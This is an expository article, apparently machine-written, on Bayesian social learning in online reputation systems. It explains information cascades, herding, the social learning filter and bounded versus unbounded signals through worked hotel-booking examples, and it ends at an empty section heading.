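# Bayesian Social Learning in Online Reputation Systems: How Ratings Aggregate Information and When They Fail

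## The problem of inferring quality from other people's decisions

Social learning means revising one's beliefs after seeing what other people choose or hearing how their choices turned out. Much of it now happens on booking sites, in online shops and on review pages, where customers who have never tried a product can see earlier customers' choices or reviews. Economists model the process with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs when evidence arrives. They mainly ask whether a long line of customers, each with a little information, eventually learns which products are good.

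A traveller has to choose between two hotels in a city she does not know. One belongs to a chain whose standard she knows. The other is independent, and she can judge it only from its photographs and a map, which give her a mildly good impression. The booking site also shows that more people chose the independent hotel this month. How much this should influence her depends on why those people chose it, and she cannot see their reasons.

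She wants to learn the independent hotel's quality, which is high (H) if it is better than the chain hotel and low (L) if it is worse. Her prior is the probability she gives to H before she has any evidence. Her impression from the photographs is a private signal, a noisy piece of evidence about quality that only she sees. In the simplest models, a signal is either good or bad, and its accuracy, p, is the probability that it points to the true quality. The photographs would be uninformative if p were 0.5 and would reveal the true quality if p were 1.

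### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the probability of H divided by the probability of L. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3, and an even chance to odds of 1. Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if quality is high (H) divided by its probability if quality is low (L). A ratio above 1 favours H, a ratio below 1 favours L, and a ratio of exactly 1 favours neither.

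Suppose p is 0.7. A high-quality hotel then produces a good signal with probability 0.7 and a low-quality hotel with probability 0.3, so the likelihood ratio is 7/3 for a good signal and 3/7 for a bad one. If the traveller starts from even odds, a good signal raises the odds that the hotel is high quality to 7/3, a probability of 0.7. This is her private belief, which is based only on her own signal.

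Now three friends, who formed their impressions separately, tell her what they thought. Two had good signals and one had a bad one. With her own, that makes three good and one bad:

7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = (7/3)² ≈ 5.44

Odds of 5.44 are a probability of 5.44/6.44, or about 0.845. The bad signal cancelled one of the good ones. In general, with g good signals and b bad ones, the posterior odds are the prior odds times (p/(1 − p)) to the power g − b. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that only the difference between g and b matters in this two-signal model. Twelve good signals and ten bad ones therefore give the same posterior odds as two good ones alone.

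| Good signals minus bad (p = 0.7, even prior) | Odds of H | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 29.6 | 0.97 |

The results in this table depend on an even prior and independent signals. If only one independent hotel in five beats the chain, the prior odds are 1/4, and the same three good signals and one bad give odds of 49/36, a probability of about 0.58. Signals are independent here if, given the true quality, one person's signal carries no information about another's. If the two friends with good impressions had both read the same travel blog, multiplying their likelihood ratios would count the blogger's opinion twice.

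### What everyone knows together

The same multiplication shows how much a crowd could know. If the hotel is of high quality, about 70 percent of signals will be good, so good signals will outnumber bad ones by an average of 0.4 per customer. Each good signal in excess of the bad ones multiplies the odds of high quality by 7/3, so the odds typically reach 99 to 1 after about fourteen customers.

A crowd that simply followed the majority of its signals would do nearly as well as the table suggests. One customer alone is wrong 30 percent of the time. With eleven customers the majority is wrong about 8 percent of the time, and with 101 customers about once in 77,000. Weaker signals slow the crowd's convergence on the right answer but don't prevent it. At an accuracy of 0.51, barely better than a coin toss, it takes about 5,700 customers to reach odds of 99 to 1, still a modest number for a large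 booking site.

Economists judge ways of sharing information against a benchmark in which every private signal is pooled. No platform achieves this, because sites record bookings and not people's private impressions. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) compares a world in which people see all earlier signals with one in which they see only earlier actions. Given the same sequence of signals, people in both worlds behave identically at the start. Once the crowd has settled on a choice, a long enough run of contrary signals can reverse it only if people can see those signals.

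*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example, credited to an anonymous referee, of how people can all choose the worse option when they see each other's decisions but not each other's private signals. One hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all start out believing there is a 51 percent chance that A is better. Ninety-nine have private signals in favour of B and one has a signal in favour of A, and all the signals are equally reliable. The person with the signal for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal for B cancels what she infers from that choice, so she falls back on the prior and also goes to A. She would have done the same with a signal for A, so her choice reveals nothing about her signal. Everyone after her reasons the same way, and all one hundred eat at A. If each signal were 70 percent accurate,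 pooling them would have put the odds in favour of B at about 10³⁶ to 1.

Each person in this example makes the best choice for herself on the evidence she has, but the evidence of ninety-nine people never reaches the others.

The public belief, written q, is the probability of high quality given only what everyone can see. Asymptotic learning means that the public belief converges to the truth as the number of customers grows. An information cascade is a state in which the best decision no longer depends on the private signal, so decisions reveal nothing new. A herd is a run in which everyone from some point on makes the same decision, right or wrong. A herd can form even when learning succeeds, since customers who all want the same thing will then herd on the better hotel. Banerjee's diners went wrong because they began to herd when only one signal had entered the public record.

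### Decisions and reports of experience

An online reputation system collects information from past customers, combines it and displays the result to new ones. In its early years eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other +1, 0 or −1 and showed the running total, while Amazon showed an average. Yelp and Tripadvisor do something similar for restaurants and hotels. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2015), in *Online Reputation and Polling Systems*, treat these sites as sensors of social opinion that measure a hidden state, the quality of the hotel or restaurant. They add that the readings are coarse because people seldom disclose their raw impressions. A guest who slept well, disliked the breakfast and found the staff charming has to combine all of that into a single rating, such as four stars.

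A platform can show two kinds of information: other people's decisions, such as bookings, purchases and lists of the most popular items, and reports of their experience, such as stars, likes and written reviews. This distinction matters throughout the theory. Marketing researchers make it too. In *Online Social Interactions*, Chen, Wang and Xie (2011) call the influence of other people's opinions word of mouth and the influence of their actions observational learning.

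A decision is evidence about what the buyer believed before buying. If an earlier traveller chose the independent hotel only because of her own good signal, her booking is as informative as that signal, with a likelihood ratio of 7/3. If she would have booked it whatever her own impression, because it was at the top of a popularity list, her booking has a likelihood ratio of 1 but looks the same on the screen.

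A review based on experience is evidence about what happened after the purchase. Suppose a good hotel pleases eight guests in ten and a poor one pleases four in ten. A "like" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4, or 2, and a "dislike" has a ratio of 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. Seven likes and three dislikes give a combined ratio of 128/27, or about 4.7, which raises the probability that the hotel is good from 0.5 to 0.83. This holds even if all ten guests booked only because the hotel was popular. Their bookings would add no information about its quality, but their reviews would still reflect their own stays. This is why Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Reviews*, find that the kind of herding seen with restaurants does not arise when customers review their own experience.

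Reviews are subject to a selection effect because they come only from people who chose to buy, and who buys depends on the product's reputation at the time. A hotel that nobody books also gets no reviews, whereas a decision not to book can be informative if the site shows it.

Seeing only what other people chose does influence people's choices. *Observational Learning* (Cai, Chen and Fang, 2009) reports an experiment at Mei Zhou Dong Po, a Beijing restaurant chain with thirteen branches and a menu of about sixty dishes. According to Duke Today (2009), the researchers recorded orders for one week in October 2006, then put placards on randomly chosen tables the following week. Diners who saw a ranking of the five most popular dishes ordered those dishes 13 to 20 percent more. The researchers found no significant effect from placards simply drawing attention to certain dishes. They also found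 modest evidence that the ranking influenced infrequent customers more, as one would expect if diners were learning from it, since regulars already know the food.

Fishman, Fishman and Gneezy (2019), in *A tale of two food stands*, came closer still to Banerjee's example. They studied university students who regularly chose between two similar-looking adjacent stands, where conversation, eye-catching displays and the wish to eat in company were unlikely to explain imitation. The students' behaviour was consistent with rational learning from other people's choices.

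Sellers have a reason to exaggerate their popularity because it attracts buyers. In February 2019, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority announced that Expedia, Booking.com and four other hotel sites had agreed not to give a false impression of a hotel's popularity. When a site says that other people are looking at the same hotel, it has to make clear that they may be searching for different dates. The regulator had also seen sites place sold-out hotels among the search results to pressure customers into booking quickly. It made no finding that the sites had broken the law. A message such as "twelve people are looking at this hotel" reports searches, which are weaker evidence of quality than bookings and so have a likelihood ratio closer to one.

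### Where the models come from

Formal models of social influence are older than the economic theory, and most came from outside economics. In the best known, which DeGroot published in 1974, each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around her. Such models describe how opinions spread, but they assume the updating rule and do not address what a person should conclude from someone else's choice.

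Two articles introduced this question in 1992, one by Banerjee in August and one by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch in October. They were written independently, though Welch had been circulating a related draft since 1989. Banerjee focused on how people who join a crowd harm those who choose after them, who can no longer benefit from the joiners' information. He showed that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch wanted to explain why fashions collapse as quickly as they form. They argued that a crowd can settle on a choice after very little evidence, so a small piece of contrary news may be enough to shift it.

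For a long time, most social learning theory dealt with observed actions rather than reviews. Models built for rating systems are more recent. Besbes and Scarsini (2018) studied customers who go by the average of past reviews and found that doing so makes them overestimate quality. Ifrach and co-authors (2019) added a seller who considers what customers will learn when setting the price. Acemoglu and colleagues then asked when, and how fast, fully Bayesian customers learn the quality of a single product, comparing a site that shows the full history of reviews with one that shows only summary statistics such as totals or averages.

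With a single product, faster learning is good for customers. Koh and Li (2025), in *Balanced Social Learning*, show that it is not always good when there are two products and customers have different tastes. For example, good early news about one hotel draws everyone there, so nobody visits or reviews the other, which might be just as good and suit some travellers better. The right kind of slower learning keeps travellers visiting both hotels for long enough to learn how good each one is.

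*Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (Zhao, 2026) also drops the assumption that customers see a fair sample of what others did. It considers platforms that display purchases more often than non-purchases. Customers who know the display rule can correct for it and, under suitable conditions, still learn the truth. If they are even slightly wrong about the rule, learning can fail.

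## How a customer updates on earlier decisions, and why updating can stop

To learn from an earlier booking, a visitor has to work out what the person who made it must have seen. The standard model makes this inference easier. Visitors arrive one at a time and choose between the independent hotel and the chain hotel. Each sees all the earlier choices in order, including choices of the chain. They all want the better hotel, their private signals are equally accurate, and everyone knows all this.

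### From one public belief to the next

Krishnamurthy and Hoiles divide each visit into four steps. First, the visitor receives a private signal. She combines it with the public belief by Bayes' rule to form her posterior belief. She then makes the decision with the lowest expected cost to herself. If the two possible mistakes are equally costly, she books the independent hotel whenever her posterior probability of high quality is above one half. Finally, everyone else sees her decision but not her signal and revises the public belief, which the next visitor starts from.

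The last step is the difficult one. Observers know the old public belief, so for each signal they can work out what a visitor with that signal would have done. They add up the probabilities of all the signals that lead to the decision they saw, first assuming that quality is high and then assuming that it is low. The ratio of the two sums is the likelihood ratio of the decision:

new public odds = old public odds × (probability under H of the signals that lead to this decision) / (probability under L of the same signals)

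Krishnamurthy and Hoiles call this rule the social learning filter and write it for any number of quality levels:

πₖ(i) ∝ πₖ₋₁(i) × Σ P(a | y, πₖ₋₁) P(y | x = i), summing over the signals y

Here π is the public belief, x is the true quality, i is one of its possible levels, and a is visitor k's decision. The term P(a | y, πₖ₋₁) is 1 if a visitor with signal y would make that decision given the old public belief, and 0 otherwise. The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to one.

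Suppose that photographs can leave a strong, fair or poor impression. A high-quality hotel produces these with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a low-quality one with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The likelihood ratios are then 4, 4/3 and 1/3. How much an observer learns from a booking depends on the hotel's reputation when the visitor made it:

| Public belief before the booking | Impressions that lead to a booking | Probability of a booking under H | Under L | Likelihood ratio of a booking |
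|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | strong | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.50 | strong or fair | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.80 | strong, fair or poor | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a public belief of 0.5, a visitor would book after either a strong or a fair impression. Observers can't tell which she had, so they give her booking a likelihood ratio between the two. At 0.4, only a strong impression could have persuaded her, so her booking is better evidence. At 0.8, she would have booked whatever she saw, so observers learn nothing from her booking.

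In social learning, the probability of a customer's decision depends on the prior public belief as well as on the true quality. *Dynamics of Social Networks* (2022) identifies this dependence as the key point of the social learning filter. It is unusual in statistics. When an engineer tracks an aircraft by radar, for example, the probability of a given reading depends on where the aircraft is, whatever the engineer already believed. The version of the filter in Krishnamurthy and Poor's *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) also allows quality to change between visits, as when a hotel gets a new manager.

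### Recommendations on a star scale

The same filter applies to ratings if a rating is treated as a decision. In Krishnamurthy and Hoiles's model, a reviewer gives the number of stars that minimises her expected penalty for inaccuracy, given her posterior belief, which already includes the reputation she saw beforehand. Readers can infer experiences from stars only if a better experience never leads to fewer stars. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles prove that this is true under two conditions.

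One is that the likelihoods are ordered, a property that mathematicians call total positivity of order 2, or TP2. For neighbouring signals y and y + 1 and neighbouring quality levels x and x + 1:

P(y+1 | x+1) / P(y | x+1) ≥ P(y+1 | x) / P(y | x)

In other words, the ratio of delightful stays to pleasant ones is never lower at a better hotel. The three impressions in the table satisfy this condition. It would fail if the best hotels left guests either delighted or appalled while middling ones left everyone content.

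The other condition concerns the cost c(x, a) of giving a stars to a hotel of quality x, which has to be submodular:

c(x+1, a+1) − c(x+1, a) ≤ c(x, a+1) − c(x, a)

The extra cost of adding a star must not increase with true quality. (The paper states the condition with the inequality reversed, but its proof uses this direction.) The condition holds if the cost is the distance between the stars given and the stars deserved. Raising a rating from three stars to four adds a star of error if the hotel deserves three and removes one if it deserves four. The condition fails for a guest who gives her favourite places lower ratings to keep them uncrowded.

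When both conditions hold, the number of stars never falls as the signal improves, for any public belief. The cost condition alone guarantees that the rating never falls as the public belief improves, for any signal. The second result means that two guests can have the same stay and leave different ratings. Suppose a hotel deserves three, four or five stars, and a particular stay has probability 0.3, 0.4 or 0.3 at those respective levels. With distance costs, a guest's best rating is the median of her posterior belief. She gives three stars if the prior public belief in the three levels was 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and five stars if it was 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

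Each star rating therefore corresponds to a range of experiences, and the ranges shift as the reputation changes. Four stars may mean an excellent stay at a hotel with a poor reputation but a mediocre stay at a celebrated one. If the reputation is so extreme that one range covers every possible stay, every customer gives the same rating, so ratings stop carrying information, just as bookings did at a public belief of 0.8.

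Krishnamurthy and Hoiles argue that the theorem makes the Bayesian model a useful idealisation even of people who never calculate, because anyone whose ratings rise with both her experience and the hotel's reputation mimics the model. This condition is weak, because a guest who gave the reputation three times its proper weight would also meet it, and readers who applied the filter to her stars would misjudge her stay.

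### Why the third visitor's booking is uninformative

In the simplest case, each signal is either good or bad and is correct with probability p = 0.7, and the prior odds are even. A visitor whose evidence is exactly balanced follows her own signal.

The first visitor books the independent hotel if her signal is good and goes to the chain if it is bad. Everyone can infer her signal from her choice, so her booking raises the public belief to 0.7. If the second visitor also has a good signal, she books, and the public belief rises to 0.845. If her signal is bad, it cancels the first visitor's good one, and she follows her own signal to the chain. Either way, her choice reveals her signal.

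Suppose the first two visitors have booked and the third has a bad signal. Her odds are 49/9 × 3/7 = 7/3, a probability of 0.7, so she books. With a good signal, her probability would be 0.93 and she would also book. Because she books either way, her booking has a likelihood ratio of (0.7 + 0.3)/(0.3 + 0.7) = 1 and leaves the public belief at 0.845. The fourth visitor and everyone after her reason the same way and also book.

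If the first two visitors had disagreed, their signals would have cancelled out and the third would have been in the first visitor's position. The history therefore reduces to one number, the independent hotel's bookings minus the chain's. Bikhchandani and colleagues make this point in a footnote to their 1992 paper. A cascade starts when the difference reaches two in either direction. After that the difference keeps growing, but the later bookings add no information about quality. If ten visitors in a row book the independent hotel, the public odds of high quality are 5.4 to 1. If all ten had decided without seeing one another's choices, the odds would be about 4,800 to 1, although the booking site would show the same ten bookings.

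Customers can enter a cascade without knowing how accurate the signals are. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) shows that with an even prior, customers who misjudge the accuracy also enter a cascade at the third decision if and only if the first two decisions agree.

### How often the crowd is right

Two visitors who decide on their own signals agree if both signals are right or both are wrong. The probability is

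p² + (1 − p)² = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

so a pair starts a cascade 58 percent of the time. The remaining 42 percent of pairs cancel out and leave the next pair to start afresh. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten visitors is 0.42⁵, or about 1.3 percent. On average only 2/0.58, or about 3.4, visitors act on their own signals before everyone else starts to follow.

Of the pairs that agree, the share that agree on the better hotel is

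p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.845

Each new pair faces the same odds, so this is also the probability that the crowd ends up at the better hotel. It equals the public belief during the cascade because that belief correctly reflects the available evidence. The visitors know there is about a 15 percent chance that they are all making a mistake, but each still does best by following the crowd.

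The result depends on what visitors do when their evidence is balanced. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' 1992 model, they toss a coin. If the first visitor books, the second may then book despite a bad signal, so two bookings are weaker evidence of two good signals. Under this rule, with p at 0.7, the first two decisions start a cascade 79 percent of the time, but only 75 percent of those cascades are right.

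| Signal accuracy p | Crowd right if balanced visitors follow their own signal | Crowd right if they toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Imitation helps least when signals are weak. At an accuracy of 0.51, a crowd of any size does barely better than one person.

The 1992 paper also proves that a cascade eventually starts with any finite number of signal values, provided that higher signals always point to higher quality and that no one who knew the true quality would be indifferent between the options. If no cascade ever started, decisions would keep revealing information until the public belief was so close to certainty that no single signal could change a decision, which is itself a cascade. The proof shows only that a cascade must start by that point. In practice it usually starts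 much earlier, which is why it can be wrong.

### The order of arrival

If the first four signals are good, good, bad and bad, everyone books the independent hotel, but if the two bad signals come first, everyone books the chain. Economists call this path dependence. Even when the independent hotel is high-quality and exactly seventy of a hundred visitors to its page have good signals, the crowd settles on the chain in about 15 percent of the possible orders of arrival.

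A small initial advantage matters too. Banerjee's diners began with a 51 percent belief that one restaurant was better, so a single choice could start a cascade in its favour, while a cascade against it still needed two. In the hotel example, with p at 0.7, a 51 percent prior raises the chance that the crowd settles on a low-quality independent hotel from 15.5 percent to 38 percent.

For the same reason, a slightly better-informed first visitor can make everyone after the second worse off. If her signals are 71 percent accurate and everyone else's are 70 percent, the second visitor follows her even when his own signal points the other way. The cascade then rests on one signal and is right 71 percent of the time instead of 84.5 percent. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such a visitor a fashion leader. They note that, according to the Talmud, judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted in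 inverse order of seniority, which kept the juniors from following the most respected judge. A booking site can't control who arrives first in this way.

### How much a crowd can know

The public belief also has a ceiling when signals can take more than two values, if the strongest favourable and unfavourable signals are equally strong. While the public belief contains no more evidence than one such signal, a contrary signal can still change a visitor's decision or leave her indifferent, so her decision may be informative and can add at most one more such signal's worth of evidence. Once the public belief contains more evidence than one such signal, no signal can outweigh it, and decisions add nothing.

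Decisions can therefore never add more information to the public belief than two of the strongest signals carry. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this the two-signal principle in their survey. When p is 0.7, the limit is odds of (7/3)², or 5.44. If the most perceptive traveller could be 90 percent accurate, the limit would be odds of 81, a probability of 0.988. A million visitors can bring the public belief no higher than a few dozen can. The limit disappears if signals can be arbitrarily strong, and sometimes if people can choose among more options than yes or no.

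### Fragility

Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if publishing one more signal, like those each person receives privately, could make the next person's decision depend on her own signal again.

In the two-signal example, suppose that a newspaper publishes an unfavourable report on the independent hotel, as accurate as one visitor's signal. The public belief falls from 0.845 to 0.7. The next visitor is then in the same position as the second visitor at the start, and she goes to the chain if her own signal is bad. The report has this effect whether it appears after two bookings or ten thousand, so a cascade does not become more stable as bookings accumulate. By contrast, where people conform because they fear sanctions or gain from doing what others do, a larger crowd is harder to move.

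How accurate a report must be to break a cascade again depends on the rule for ties. If visitors whose evidence is balanced follow their own signals, a report slightly less accurate than a private signal leaves the cascade intact. If they toss coins, a report needs to be only about 57 percent accurate to break it, because observers know that the second booking may have been the result of a coin toss.

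Visitors may also return to their own signals if they suspect that the facts have changed. Suppose they hear a rumour of new management, and a new manager is as likely to run a good hotel as a poor one. If p is 0.7, they use their own signals once they think the chance of a change is 42 percent. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which a 10 percent chance is enough, but under their coin-toss rule this requires private signals that are nearly 90 percent accurate. If signals are less accurate, the chance of a change must be higher.

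The 1992 paper gives a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where a hybrid seed corn yielded three times as much as the old one. The share of 84 growers who planted it rose from none in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent two years later when the villagers decided it tasted worse. The speed of the reversal fits the theory. But the villagers had eaten the corn, so they were probably learning more from experience than from one another's decisions.

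Because cascades are fragile, a crowd can also correct its mistakes. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate the effect of occasionally making an extra signal public when signals are 75 percent accurate. By the thousandth person, the crowd has settled on the right choice with probability 0.81 if there are no public releases, 0.86 if there is one on average, and 0.98 if there are ten. If releases continue indefinitely, the crowd eventually settles on the right choice. Public information released after a cascade has begun helps everyone who comes later, since their decisions would have revealed nothing anyway. Before the first decision it can do harm, because a weak early report may start a cascade that stops people from revealing better information, much as the 51 percent prior does.

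People who refuse to follow the crowd can play the same role. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2018) studies a sequence in which some visitors act only on their own signals. Everyone knows how common these visitors are, but not who they are. If the crowd has wrongly settled on the independent hotel, 70 percent of these visitors go to the chain. If the crowd is right, only 30 percent do. Later visitors can eventually tell the two cases apart by counting how many people choose the chain.

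These independent visitors have to become rarer over time, since 30 percent of them choose badly, but if they become rare too quickly, a wrong cascade can last forever. Peres and colleagues prove that under the best policy, the visitor at position t ignores the crowd with a probability proportional to 1/t, and the chance of a wrong choice falls at the same rate. For p = 0.7, the probability of ignoring the crowd is about 24/t, so the thousandth visitor would ignore the crowd 2.4 percent of the time and choose the wrong hotel roughly 0.7 percent of the time. The number of independent visitors needed grows only with the logarithm of the crowd's size.

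Rewarding people for testing quality is less reliable. In *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2025), each person can pay for an imperfect public test after seeing her private signal. A successful test proves that quality is high and earns her a bounty. In one version of the model, the tests eliminate wrong cascades when quality is low but make them more likely when it is high. For example, a visitor with a good signal about a good hotel orders a test instead of making a booking that would have started a correct cascade. If the test fails, later visitors may avoid the hotel. A larger bounty can make both proof and this mistake more likely.

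### Cascades and herds

In the two-signal model, a cascade always produces a herd. Once the cascade starts, no new information becomes public, so each later visitor faces the same decision as the previous visitor and makes the same choice.

Outside that model, a herd and a cascade don't always occur together. If a well-known critic whose signals are 90 percent accurate arrives during a cascade, a bad signal lowers her odds from 5.44 to 0.6 and she goes to the chain. Her choice ends the herd, even though the visitors before her were in a cascade, and anyone who knows how accurate she is will take that choice seriously. Visitors can also all make the same decision without being in a cascade. With a wider range of signals, each visitor might have seen something bad enough to send her to the chain, even if none of them did. Every booking in such a run is a little more evidence for the independent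 hotel, because it shows that the visitor didn't see anything that bad.

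## Which private information and preferences lead to the right answer, and how fast

If each booking in a run adds a little evidence, the total may build up to certainty or level off short of it. In the two-signal model it levels off at odds of 5.44 to 1. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that, in general, the outcome depends mostly on how strong the rarest private signals can be, and also on what visitors want and how many options they have.

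### Why the public belief settles down

The public belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next visitor's choice equals its current value. Take the hotel whose photographs leave a strong, fair or poor impression. At a public belief of 0.5, the next visitor books with probability 0.6, which raises the belief to 2/3, or goes to the chain with probability 0.4, which lowers it to 1/4. The average is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.5. If observers expected the belief to rise on average, they would already have raised it.

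A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the hotel is high-quality and nothing otherwise, and always sells for the current public belief. A bettor buys whenever the price falls below 0.4 and sells whenever it rises above 0.6, so each round trip earns her at least 0.2. She can lose money only on a final ticket she never resells, which cost her less than 0.4. The price is fair, so her expected profit is zero and she can complete no more than two round trips on average. The same argument works for any two prices, so the belief cannot keep swinging between them forever.

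This argument does not guarantee that the belief converges to the truth, but it does imply that the public can never become certain of something false. If quality is high, the odds against high quality are also a martingale, so from an even start the chance that they ever reach 20 to 1 is at most one in twenty. The public can still become fairly confident in the wrong answer.

The public belief can settle only where one more decision would not change it, either at certainty or at a belief so strong that no private signal could alter the decision. Once the belief settles, decisions settle too. A visitor who breaks with the crowd knows everything the public knows and also has a private signal, so anyone without a signal should copy her. Her choice therefore moves the public belief to her side of one half. If visitors kept switching forever, the belief would keep crossing one half and could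 not converge. So a herd always forms eventually, and the open question is whether it forms on the better hotel.

### Bounded and unbounded signals

Signals are bounded if no visitor's private belief can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, and unbounded if private beliefs can come arbitrarily close to both, however rarely. Smith and Sørensen proved that, with two quality levels, the crowd is sure to learn the truth if signals are unbounded and can settle on the wrong hotel if they are bounded.

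With unbounded signals, the public belief cannot settle at, say, 0.9. If it did, a fixed share of visitors would still have signals strong enough to send them to the chain, and that share would be larger if quality were low. Each decision would therefore be informative, and an endless series of them would eventually make observers certain. With bounded signals the argument fails, because at a high enough belief nobody's signal is strong enough to change their decision.

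Signals can also be unbounded in only one direction. Photographs might occasionally show near-proof that a hotel is bad, such as bedbugs, but never near-proof that it is good. The crowd will then eventually stop choosing a bad hotel, but it can avoid a good one forever.

Two examples show the difference. In both, a visitor's impression is a score s between 0 and 1, and a formula gives the density of each score (how common it is).

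In the bounded pair, all scores are equally common if quality is low (density 1), and high scores are more common if quality is high (density 1/2 + s). The likelihood ratio of a score is 1/2 + s, so the highest score multiplies the odds of high quality by 1.5 and the lowest halves them. In the unbounded pair, the density is 2 − 2s if quality is low and 2s if it is high. The likelihood ratio is s/(1 − s), which ranges from zero to infinity, and a visitor's private belief equals her score.

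Applying the rule for updating on decisions gives short formulas. With the bounded pair, as long as the public odds of high quality are between 2/3 and 2,

after a booking: new odds = 0.75 × old odds + 0.5

after a choice of the chain: new odds = 0.25 × old odds + 0.5

With the unbounded pair, each booking adds 2 to the odds of high quality, and each choice of the chain adds 2 to the odds against it.

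| Bookings in a row from an even start | Bounded pair: odds of H (probability) | Unbounded pair: odds of H (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 (0.56) | 3 (0.75) |
| 3 | 1.58 (0.61) | 7 (0.88) |
| 10 | 1.94 (0.66) | 21 (0.95) |
| 100 | 2.00 (0.67) | 201 (0.995) |

### Limit cascades

With the bounded pair, a cascade would start at odds of 2, where a visitor would book even after the worst impression. After n bookings in a row the odds are 2 − 0.75ⁿ, which approaches 2 but never reaches it, so every visitor could still choose the chain. If the hotel is poor, the chance that the next visitor does so is 1.4 percent after ten bookings, and it falls by about a quarter with each further booking. The chance that no visitor to a poor hotel ever chooses the chain after those ten bookings is about 94 percent.

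Economists call this a limit cascade. The public belief approaches, but never reaches, a level at which signals would stop mattering, and from some point on everyone makes the same choice, which may be wrong. If quality is high, the odds against it end at either 1/2 or 3/2 and must average 1 by the martingale property, so each outcome has probability one half. Visitors therefore eventually stop booking half of all good hotels, and by the same reasoning they keep booking a quarter of poor ones. Overall the crowd is right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for a visitor who looked only at the photographs.

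Economists disagree about how much the distinction between a cascade and a limit cascade matters. Smith and Sørensen's entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* treats true cascades as the exception. These arise whenever signals take a finite number of values, as in the early models, but not with the most common continuous distributions. Bikhchandani and colleagues reply that the practical implication is essentially the same, since society may settle on the wrong choice forever in either case. They are right for anyone reading a booking site, because the record of bookings looks the same.

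Limit cascades are also fragile. With the bounded pair, one visitor who goes to the chain after ten bookings lowers the odds from 1.94 to 0.99. With the unbounded pair, the odds go from 21 to 1 in favour to about 2 to 1 against. Smith and Sørensen doubt that one dissenter among a million could have such an effect in practice. They show that the jump disappears if some people choose at random, for example if 10 percent always pick one option and 10 percent the other, because observers then attribute a very surprising choice to one of these people. The random choices don't change the levels at which the public belief can settle.

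### Finer choices

Bounded signals can prevent learning because a yes-or-no decision hides most of what a visitor believes. Suppose each visitor instead posts a number between 0 and 1, and her penalty is the square of its distance from the truth, where 1 means high quality and 0 means low. Her best choice is her posterior belief that quality is high. Later visitors can work out her signal exactly from that number, so learning succeeds even with weak signals.

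Bikhchandani and colleagues credit Ali with the general principle that the crowd eventually learns, whatever the signals, if decisions are responsive, meaning that even a small difference in belief changes them. Lee had shown earlier, for two-valued signals and the squared penalty, that a finite list of options can lead to wrong cascades, because at least one option is then best for a whole range of beliefs.

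Even with many options, a crowd can settle on the wrong answer if visitors with a range of beliefs all choose the same one. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a scale that stops at 0.75. If signals are 70 percent accurate, then once good signals outnumber bad ones by three, a visitor with a bad signal still believes in high quality with probability 0.845 and posts the maximum, as does everyone else. A poor hotel reaches this point with probability (3/7)³, or about 8 percent, which is roughly half the 15.5 percent chance that the crowd settles on booking it when visitors can only book or not book. *Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) gives a similar example with a gap in the scale. Visitors can choose 0 or anything from 0.5 to 1, so everyone whose belief is below 0.25 chooses 0, and the crowd can get stuck there if signals are bounded.

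An extra option can also make things worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues warn that people can settle on an attractive middle option before they have revealed their signals. For instance, suppose each visitor has a 70 percent accurate signal and earns 1 for choosing the better of two hotels and 0 for the worse one. Now add a third hotel that is worth a certain 0.71 to everyone. The first visitor expects only 0.70 from following her signal, so she takes the third hotel, and so does everyone after her. She gains 0.01, but each later visitor loses about 0.13, because without the third hotel they would have followed a crowd that is right 84.5 percent of the time.

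### Visitors who want opposite things

So far we have assumed that all visitors want the same thing. Smith and Sørensen found that learning can fail even with unbounded signals if visitors want different things and the site does not show who booked.

Suppose a hotel is either lively or quiet, and signals follow the unbounded pair. Seventy percent of visitors want a lively hotel, and book unless they are more than 80 percent sure that it is quiet. The other 30 percent want a quiet one, and book if they think it is more likely to be quiet than lively. When the public belief that the hotel is lively reaches about 0.685, 72 percent of visitors book whether it is lively or quiet. Bookings then carry no information about which it is, although every visitor still uses her own signal.

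Smith and Sørensen call this confounded learning. It is stable, in that a public belief close enough to such a point has a positive chance of converging to it. It requires groups with opposed preferences, and with more than two options and unbounded signals it arises only by coincidence, according to Ohio State University's lecture notes on the article. If the site in the lively-or-quiet example labelled each booking by type of traveller, the bookings would become informative again.

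### More than two quality levels

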